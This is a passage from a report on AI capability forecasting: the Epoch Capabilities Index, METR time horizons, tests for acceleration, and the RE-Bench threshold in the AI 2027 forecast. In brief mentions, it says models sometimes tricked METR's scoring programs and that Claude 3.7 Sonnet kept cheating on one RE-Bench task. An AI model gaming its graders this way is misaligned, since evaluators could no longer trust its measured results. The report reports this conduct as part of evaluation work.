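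Epoch AI now sets the index's scale with two models instead, stretching and shifting it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These models scored 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 points on the index.

### The trend since 2023

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores they would have had if every model had been tested on every benchmark. They left out models with three or fewer scores, and their main analysis starts in 2023 because earlier results are sparse.

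The capability scores of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5, which scored 2.09, and GPT-5. Including the sparse results from before 2023 lowers the rate to 0.42 units a year.

To test how well such a trend forecasts, Ho and colleagues fitted it only to models released before September 2024 and extended the line over the following year. The line was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen the worst possible cutoff, just before the first reasoning models, and every model that later raised the frontier was a reasoning model. The small miss is therefore encouraging, but this is one forecast over one year, and the miss was larger when they included the older data.

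### What the scale implies for time horizons

A capability score of 2.65 is hard to interpret by itself, so Ho and colleagues compared their scores with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. The capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). Single benchmarks usually explained less. The median R² across the 18 with enough data was 0.62, and GPQA Diamond's was 0.75. FrontierMath's was 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

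The fitted formula is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5 this gives about three hours, against METR's measurement of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Ho and colleagues used the formula to project the time horizon of frontier models in October 2028, but their published figures don't fit it well. They expect a capability score of about 4.4 by then and convert this to a time horizon of 17 weeks. The table shows what the formula gives for 4.4, for 4.3 (GPT-5's score plus three years of growth at 0.55 a year), and for 4.5 (the score used in an appendix to the paper).

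| Capability score | Time horizon in hours | In 40-hour weeks | In 168-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1,330 | 33 | 8 |
| 4.4 | 1,920 | 48 | 11 |
| 4.5 | 2,780 | 70 | 17 |

The published figure of 17 weeks results only from using a score of 4.5 and counting all 168 hours in a week. Time horizons count working time, so 40-hour weeks are the natural unit. With that unit, a score of 4.4 corresponds to 48 weeks, nearly a full working year.

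The doubling time has a similar problem, since the paper gives about five months in the text and about four in a footnote. A rise of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, which is a doubling every 4.1 months. A five-month doubling time corresponds to growth of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the confidence interval.

These figures are all imprecise, because the exponential magnifies small differences. An error of 0.1 units changes the time horizon by a factor of 1.45. The confidence interval on the trend alone means that a three-year projection ranges from about 16 working weeks to about 180. The formula has done well so far over a shorter period. Starting from GPT-5, the trend reaches about 3.34 units, or 38 hours, in November 2026. In its update that month, METR estimated the best models' time horizon at roughly a working week.

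### Looking for a change of pace

If AI starts to speed up its own development, capability scores should rise faster. Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method could detect this. They created simulated models whose rate of improvement doubled at a known date, gave each model scores on a quarter of the benchmarks and added noise. They then ran the usual fit, drew a line with one bend through the frontier scores and compared the slopes on either side of the bend.

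With moderate noise, the doubling was detectable two to three months after it began. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the speed-up did. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long.

In artificial data with no speed-up, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Suppose progress really doubles in 20 of 100 periods and the method catches all 20. It would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so only two in five alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method only as a prompt to look for other evidence.

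On the real data, growth sped up in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a ratio of 1.95, just short of the factor of two that the test required. Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with the index and found a 90% acceleration in the same month. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, dated to October 2024.

The bend in April 2024 came too early for the usual explanation, reasoning models, since OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, that September. The shape of the fitted line may account for the gap. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted two separate lines and found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already almost five points above the other. A single bent line can't jump, so it has to steepen early to make up those points. Extended backwards, the two lines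 cross in February 2024, close to where the bend appeared.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight curves predicted later results on four measures: the index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML. On the first three, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the shape of the growth remains uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training may have helped less there because models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

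Lewis proposes another explanation for the apparent acceleration in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Many new benchmarks appeared around when reasoning models did, and most of them tested mathematics, coding and other multi-step work, which those models do best. The general scale may have tilted towards these skills, so that gains in reasoning looked like faster progress in all capabilities. Lewis points out that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, as one would expect after such a shift. METR's tasks also change partway up the scale, from very short software actions to longer projects, so its time horizons may be distorted in the same way.

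The WeirdML result fits both accounts. Lewis expects no acceleration there because a single benchmark has no mix of skills that could shift, while Epoch AI expects none because developers weren't training for that kind of task. Epoch AI warns that the three measures with an acceleration are mostly about programming and mathematics. There is good evidence that AI began to improve faster at those two in 2024, but much weaker evidence of a general acceleration.

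### Where the links can fail

The accuracy of a link between two tests depends on the models that took both. In the worked example, only one model did. If B were a coding test and that model were unusually good at coding, it might have scored 27% on B instead of 12%. B would then seem only three units harder than A, and every model that took only B would get a capability score one unit too low. When many models with different strengths take both tests, such errors tend to cancel out.

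A frontier model that scores 99% on the old tests and 1% on the new ones can't link the two sets, because each score is consistent with a wide range of abilities. The index therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. It also keeps long-saturated tests such as WinoGrande and GSM8K, which no longer distinguish between current models but connect older models to the scale.

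New benchmarks are hard to place while every model scores near zero. Suppose the best model scores 2% on a new test. If the test's slope is like ARC-AGI's, its difficulty is about 19 points above the model, and at 14 points a year the best models would reach 50% in 16 months. If the slope is like WeirdML's, the gap is about 49 points, and reaching 50% would take three and a half years. Only higher scores can show which slope is right. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Screening out questions that current models can answer makes the overestimate worse.

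A single number also can't show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. For Gemini models the pattern was roughly the reverse. Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data and found and named a second dimension, "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. The single number still summarises most models well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. But a highly specialised model can score low on the index and still be excellent at its own job, so Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

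The choice of benchmarks matters too. Ho and colleagues re-estimated the trend 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time. The median was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of results between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend doesn't depend on a few tests. This check can't rule out the tilt that Lewis describes, because a random selection has about the same mix of subjects as the full set. Ho and colleagues also compared benchmarks that developers mention in their announcements with the rest. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

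The fit also depends on how results are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves and entering each separately would double its influence, although the questions and answers would be the same.

### A straight line on a chosen scale

The distances between models' capability scores come from the logistic curve that Ho and colleagues assumed. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark equals 0.4 units, while a rise from 88% to 98% equals 1.9. The frontier's scores have risen in nearly straight lines, but because they depend on this assumption, they do not establish that AI ability grows at a constant rate.

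They also tried a simpler curve, in which the score rises in a straight line with capability until it reaches 100%. Under that curve the two rises are equal. The simpler curve explained 87% of the variation in scores, against 86% for the logistic curve, and the two did about equally well on scores left out of the fit. The data therefore don't favor either set of distances.

Capability scores, like chess ratings, can also be converted to an exponential scale and back. Replacing every capability score C with e^C, and changing the curve to match, leaves every predicted benchmark score the same, but a trend that rose by 0.55 units a year now grows by a factor of 1.73 a year.

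Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the index. Lewis objects that the steps are equal only because of the assumed curve. Test makers have the same problem when they link exams for different school years. Depending on the method, the gaps between pupils seem to widen or narrow as they get older, and there is little evidence for which is true. A 10-point gain also changes the odds of success by different amounts on different benchmarks, multiplying them by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI.

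People's impressions of models can't establish whether the scale is accurate. In the version of the fit with older data, GPT-4 was 0.6 units above GPT-3 and GPT-5 was 1.0 above GPT-4, but many users thought the earlier jump was bigger. Ho and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 was less of a surprise because models such as GPT-4o and o3 were released in between. They also warn that the GPT-3 figure is based on very little data.

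Forecasts of the scores themselves are again unaffected, and evidence of a sudden bend still holds to some extent. A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve but can't put a corner in it, so a sharp bend needs some other cause, whether in the models or in the mix of tests. Gradual speeding up or slowing down, however, could come from the choice of scale alone.

### Do other indices agree?

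Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a separate capability scale to measure how fast AI prices have fallen, adjusted for improvements in the models. The scale covers 782 models and 64 benchmarks, with GPQA Diamond as the reference point and ten older benchmarks to link the generations. Zhu's ranking and the index's had a correlation of 0.93 across the 504 models on both scales.

Zhu took the benchmark scores from Epoch AI's own database, so the agreement shows only that two ways of fitting much the same data give similar rankings. Zhu says almost any competent measure would pass such checks. A more independent comparison, with users' votes on the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, gave a correlation of 0.70 across 69 models. Zhu also checked the scale against rankings from the individual questions of five benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73, but the correlation for chess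 puzzles was only 0.10.

Zhu's most useful test for forecasters concerns the distances between models' scores. Six of the nine linking benchmarks Zhu could check behaved differently for newer and older models, possibly because the newer ones had seen the questions in training. Removing all six hardly changed the order of the models (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the price results a great deal. When Zhu took the capability scores at face value, prices for a given level of capability fell by 59% a year with all ten linking benchmarks and by 32% a year with the remaining four. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the estimate dropped less, from 40% to 29%, and the difference could have been chance.

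A trendline depends on the distances between models' scores, so two scales can rank models almost identically and still show different rates of improvement. Zhu found too few overlapping results to tell whether capability is a single dimension.

The choice of benchmarks can also affect the results. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to build an internal version of the index and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version has more coding and agent tasks, while the top scores on Epoch AI's depend mostly on mathematics. Todd would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding and agent skills matter more for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Globaia, the benchmark trend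 in METR's assessment of Anthropic comes from the company's own version, which outsiders can't reproduce.

### The index in late 2026

The index now draws on 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. METR's time horizons are one of the 59, so a close match between the index and the time horizons is weaker evidence than it was in the original paper, where the two were separate.

In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, before GPT-6 Astra joined the index, the leaders were close together.

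| Model | Released | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

The last three intervals overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from the index which of these models is best. Claude Fable 5's interval is 6.4 points wide, which is more than five months of progress at the current rate. Part of that width comes from the choice of reference points, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty by definition and the intervals describe each model's position relative to them. Obscure older models often have much wider intervals. LLaMA-7B's is almost 18 points wide.

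No model released between mid-June and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, while the trendline rose by more than two points. Gaps of three months or more between records also occurred in late 2024 and early 2025, when the trend was no slower. Epoch AI's trendline reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for a new frontier model. That interval accounts for uncertainty in the scores and the usual scatter around the line, but not for another change of slope like the one in 2024.

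## Measuring difficulty in human working time

An index score of 155 shows that a model is ahead of one with 150, but not what either can do. METR's time horizon expresses difficulty in a more familiar unit, the working time of a skilled person. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), task length is a useful measure because AI agents often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

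### Timing the experts

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It finds most of them through its staff's professional networks, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). They need a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant experience, and must pass a qualifying task in their field.

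METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, estimates that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. For tasks with no reliable human time, it generally uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks at 29% in the version they analysed.

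The people doing the tasks start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would finish sooner. The time horizon also doesn't measure how long a model works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A long task has to be a single piece of work. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

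### From successes to a time horizon

METR runs a model six times on every task, inside software that gives it tools and manages each step. Staff then look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve that links the probability of success, p, to the task's human time, t. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses a convenient form of it:

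p = σ(β(log h − log t))

σ is the logistic function, as in the capability index, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The fit finds the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures.

The next table shows the curve for a hypothetical model with a two-hour time horizon, where each doubling of task length lowers the logit by 0.6.

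| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The same curve gives an 80% time horizon of 24 minutes. METR publishes both figures for each model.

Tasks that take people about the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks is thus an average, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower.

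The last step is to fit the trend over release dates. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-2's time horizon at about two seconds and GPT-5's at about three hours. The horizon therefore grew 5,400-fold in the 78 months between the two models, which is 12.4 doublings, or one every 6.3 months. METR's line through all the models that set a record gives almost the same doubling time, 196 days. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the method doesn't use release dates to estimate the time horizons, so it didn't build the exponential growth into the results.

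### No longest time, but a longest task

Any set of tasks has a longest task, even though working time itself has no maximum. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the longest in the enlarged set take about 30 hours.

The fitted curve can put a time horizon beyond the longest task, so time horizons don't bunch together at the top as percentage scores do. However, estimates beyond the longest task are very uncertain. If success falls as steeply as in the table above, a model with a 16-hour time horizon should solve 37% of 30-hour tasks, and one with a 64-hour time horizon should solve 66%. On five such tasks, the first model would solve about two and the second about three. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, so repeating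 the runs adds little information, and only more long tasks can narrow the range.

METR expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes 73 additions, 15 removals and revisions to 53 other tasks. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The changes lowered the top of the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

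The new tasks also changed the results for models that METR had already tested.

| Model | Original tasks | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The trendline became steeper because the older models' time horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. The next table gives the doubling times, with the implied annual growth in brackets. For the longest period, METR kept its original estimates for models from before 2023.

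| Period | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold) | 197 days (3.6-fold) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold) | 131 days (6.9-fold) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10-fold) | 89 days (17-fold) |

The two versions cover mostly the same models, so the change from 10-fold to 17-fold growth came largely from changing the tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. A forecaster who combined old and new estimates without noticing the change in tasks could have reported a sudden acceleration.

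METR changed its testing software at the same time. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with the new, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR attributes only a small part of the overall revision to the software, but a model's measured time horizon can differ by this much even when the tasks stay the same.

The enlarged set was soon too easy as well. METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February and estimated about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to about eight or 20 hours. METR gave its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

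Longer tasks would fix this, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. At METR's typical rate of about four attempts per task, 30 such tasks would cost almost $1 million. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs to take part.

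### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published new results and warned in the title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal reports a time horizon of about a working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months, both from the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added.

That doubling time is about 110 days, almost exactly what the original tasks gave for the period since 2024. It is longer than the 89 days from version 1.1, but it comes from different tasks and includes newer models, so the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown. It does suggest that version 1.1 may have overstated the rate of growth. Going from GPT-5's 214 minutes to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours takes about 3.5 doublings, and the two models came out about 13 months apart, so each doubling took about 3.7 months, which roughly agrees with the 110-day estimate.

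The update also includes work that a program can't score, such as rating philosophical arguments and designing new evaluations that METR's researchers then grade. METR had already begun using such tasks when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release. METR (2026) gave the model five tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments that people had already rated and a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

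The models did worse on these tasks than on programming. They were worse than people at rating the arguments, according to a Newsroom America article that summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The article is inconsistent about evaluation design. It says that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, but also that Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models were what METR calls "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar". If these descriptions are right, models have improved at this work too, but are still barely good enough.

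Grades like "borderline" can't go on the time-horizon chart because they aren't measured in hours, so they have no doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on this kind of work. The 3.6-month figure therefore describes progress on tasks with checkable results. Developers can also train models on such tasks by trial and error, which is one reason to expect faster progress on them than on other work.

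### How wrong the human times could be

METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exactly known, even when it comes from two or three people or from an estimate. In the November 2026 robustness check, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through to the time horizons and the trend.

Allowing for chance variation in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed attempts had a larger effect, raising the time horizons by 28 to 47%. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would probably take a typical person longer than that, so leaving out the attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. Counting failures may overcorrect, since people also fail for reasons unrelated to a task's length.

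If all of METR's times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from each other, the result would be off by the factor of 2.3 mentioned earlier. For GPT-5, the correct figure could then be anywhere from about an hour and a half to eight hours, instead of 214 minutes.

The doubling time still moved by less than 10%, but an error that grows with task length could change it more. Suppose METR's times are right for one-minute tasks but double the true time for eight-hour tasks. The two lengths are then 7.9 doublings apart instead of 8.9, and a measured doubling time of four months should be four and a half.

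ErnestScribbler identifies one possible error of this kind that METR's public data can't rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and time horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. The estimated times for long tasks could also bias the trend, in either direction. Kwa accepts that such an error could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025. The long-run trend since 2019 is much less sensitive to it, because the trend spans a roughly 10,000-fold range of task lengths and a twofold error at one end would hardly change its slope.

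### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

Even perfect human times would only be useful if longer tasks were also harder for models. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The October 2026 study by Nguyen and Fithian, who found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, replaced this assumption with a more flexible one:

logit(p) = α − β f(log t)

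α is the model's ability, and f is a spline that can bend but never fall, so longer tasks can't be easier on average. All the models share the same f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI.

To test whether the extra flexibility was worthwhile, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into 79 families of related tasks, then repeatedly fitted the curves to about four-fifths of the families and predicted the models' results on the rest. Both of their versions beat the straight-line method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the straight line and the spline give nearly the same curves.

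The study therefore leaves the recent part of METR's trend almost unchanged, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. But it changes the meaning of some older jumps. The increase from a 4-minute to a 15-minute time horizon looks like almost two doublings on METR's chart, though the chance of success hardly changed at any task length.

When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities α without converting them into time, they reproduced METR's chart almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's line continues straight through the flat stretch, so its figures behave like general ability scores expressed in minutes. This matters little to a forecaster tracking ability, but it may mislead one who takes the minutes literally, as the length of task a model of that era could do.

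Nobody knows how difficulty for AI rises with human working time beyond 30 hours. If week-long and month-long tasks turn out to be about equally hard for AI, a small improvement will take models from one to the other, and the trend in task length will seem to accelerate. If difficulty rises unusually fast there, the trend will slow down even though models are improving as before. Checks on a straight-line fit wouldn't reveal either pattern.

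In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time hardly predicted models' success at understanding videos, and an April 2026 study with a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, didn't correlate with models' success. Where the method does work, time horizons can differ widely between fields. METR found that they were similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight.

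### What a time horizon of months would mean

At 3.6 months per doubling, models would go from week-long tasks to month-long tasks in about seven months. It isn't clear what a measurement of a month or more would describe, and Kwa, who helped invent the method, has given several reasons for doubt.

Reasonable people could choose different tasks and get quite different trends. METR builds tasks slightly beyond what it expects the next models to do, and there is no agreed collection of month-long tasks to sample from. Version 1.1 of its task set changed the estimated doubling time since 2024 by almost a fifth, although most of the tasks were in the original set.

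A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that lasts for months involves other people. Kwa asks whether a three-year time horizon would mean that a model could replace someone on a three-year project who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project without feedback. These abilities are very different, and METR couldn't tell them apart because it had no tasks with back-and-forth between the model and a person.

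METR's rule against divisible tasks also makes it harder to measure the length of large projects. Suppose ten people finish a software project in five weeks, for a total of 2,000 working hours. If their parts were independent, the longest task was 200 hours. If each part depended on the others, the project may count as a longer task, but nobody has measured how long one person would take alone. Because large projects are usually organised so that people can divide them, indivisible tasks that take one person a year may be rare.

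The required success rate also matters. A 50% success rate is of little use for work where mistakes are serious or hard to notice, and Kwa thinks some tasks need at least 98% before they are worth automating. METR doesn't publish 99% time horizons, because measuring them would take, by Kwa's estimate, about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. For month-long tasks, one human attempt at each of the 300 would cost about $2.4 million at METR's lowest rate of pay. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's 99% time horizon would be zero.

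A claim that AI has a time horizon of three months is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of task, the amount of help from people and the success rate. In practice, METR's tasks determine most of these details for horizons of a few hours, but forecasters who extrapolate the trend to months have to choose them first.

### Benchmark tasks and work inside companies

METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work they scored substantially lower when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

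Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's own figures. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for the same model and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam puts the 80% time horizon of the best model available on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply time horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

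OpenAI agrees there is a gap. According to Newsroom America, the company said in a post two days before METR's update that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. How to interpret that gap is still disputed.

Naam's essay responds to three objections. The first is that Naam converted these models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements. This adds uncertainty, but probably not enough to explain a 33-fold difference. Under the conversion formula from the previous section, an error that large would require the capability score to be off by almost a full unit, or about 20 months of progress.

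Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Naam had little Anthropic data because the company has published less about its internal work. Such a lead might explain part of the larger ratios, which compare the companies' models with the best available. It can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because those compare each model with itself.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR checks that people can do its tasks, but an employee may ask a model for something nobody could do with the information given. The next table shows the effect on the hypothetical model from the start of this section.

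| Share of impossible tasks | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 10% | 93 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 15% | 79 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 20% | 67 minutes | none |

If 15% of requests are impossible, the 50% time horizon falls by a third and the 80% time horizon by four fifths. If 20% are impossible, the model can't reach 80% success however short the tasks are. In this example, impossible tasks would explain the whole 33-fold gap if they made up 19% of requests. If they made up less, some of the gap would reflect a real difference between benchmark tasks and company work. Comparing the two at 50% success would be a much fairer test.

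Kwa gives a separate reason to distrust 80% time horizons. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers for each model, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes less steep, which can lower the 80% time horizon even though the model does no worse on short tasks.

For forecasting, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, so at the current pace real work would lag the benchmark by about 18 months. If the gap is widening, progress is slower on real work than on the benchmark, and the benchmark trend is a poor guide to it. Naam cites the slow growth of OpenAI's internal time horizon between June and October as evidence that the gap is widening.

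That is a short period, in which METR's trend predicts only slightly more than one doubling. Employees also tend to give models harder work as the models improve, which can hold down the success rate at any given task length. METR's tasks don't have this problem, because every model tested on a given version of the task set gets the same tasks. To find out whether the gap is growing, a company would have to give each new model the same sample of its real tasks.

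## Benchmark thresholds used as endpoints in forecasts

To get a date from a trendline, a forecaster must first choose a threshold for it to cross. The threshold may be a test score, a time horizon or a description such as "can do all the work of an AI researcher". Critics usually scrutinize the trend more than the threshold, though changing either can move the date by years.

### How far the choice moves the date

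The table is based on the steady trend from the first section, in which ability rises by one logit a year. Years are counted from when models solve half of a test's sound questions.

| Threshold | Test ceiling 100% | Test ceiling 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | never |

If ability rises by one logit a year and the answer key is perfect, models reach 99% more than four and a half years after they reach 50%. If 5% of the questions are faulty, models never reach 99%, however capable they become. An error in the estimated rate of progress also shifts the forecast date more when the threshold is higher. If the forecaster knows only that ability rises by 0.7 to 1.4 logits a year, going from 50% to 90% takes between 1.6 and 3.1 years, and going from 50% to 99% takes between 3.3 and 6.6 years.

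Time horizons have no ceiling, but the date they reach a given threshold depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, it puts them at a half to a third as long as on METR's, a much smaller gap than Naam found. Time horizons on the easy-to-check tasks are therefore 40 to 60 times longer than on the internal ones. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, "a time horizon of one month" would arrive 19 to 21 months sooner on the easy-to-check tasks than on the internal ones.

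Endpoints defined in words can differ by much more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines.

### RE-Bench in the AI 2027 forecast

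*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within two years. The forecast behind it, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition also requires that the company could run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

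No benchmark measures whether an AI is a superhuman coder, so in their preferred method, the forecasters first estimated when AI would reach a certain score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. They then added the time to get from that score to a superhuman coder.

A RE-Bench score of 1.0 matches a reference solution, and better solutions score higher, with no fixed maximum. The median score for human experts was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI result was about 0.6, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with several attempts per task. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because models could do well on it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating.

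They set the threshold at 1.5, roughly the score they thought the best human would average in eight hours, and called reaching it "saturation". By this report's definition, the test might not be saturated at that point, because models' scores could still differ and improve.

They estimated the date of the crossing by fitting a logistic curve to the record scores. They assumed an upper limit of about 2.0, with uncertainty described by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25. The fitted curve reached 1.5 in 2026, and they reported that moving the limit by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year.

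The next table shows how far a model scoring 0.6 still has to go under different limits, using the conversion for an unknown ceiling from the second section.

| Assumed ceiling | 1.5 as a share of the ceiling | Logits from 0.6 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 67% | 1.7 |
| 2.0 | 75% | 1.9 |
| 1.75 | 86% | 2.4 |
| 1.67 | 90% | 2.8 |
| 1.55 | 97% | 3.9 |
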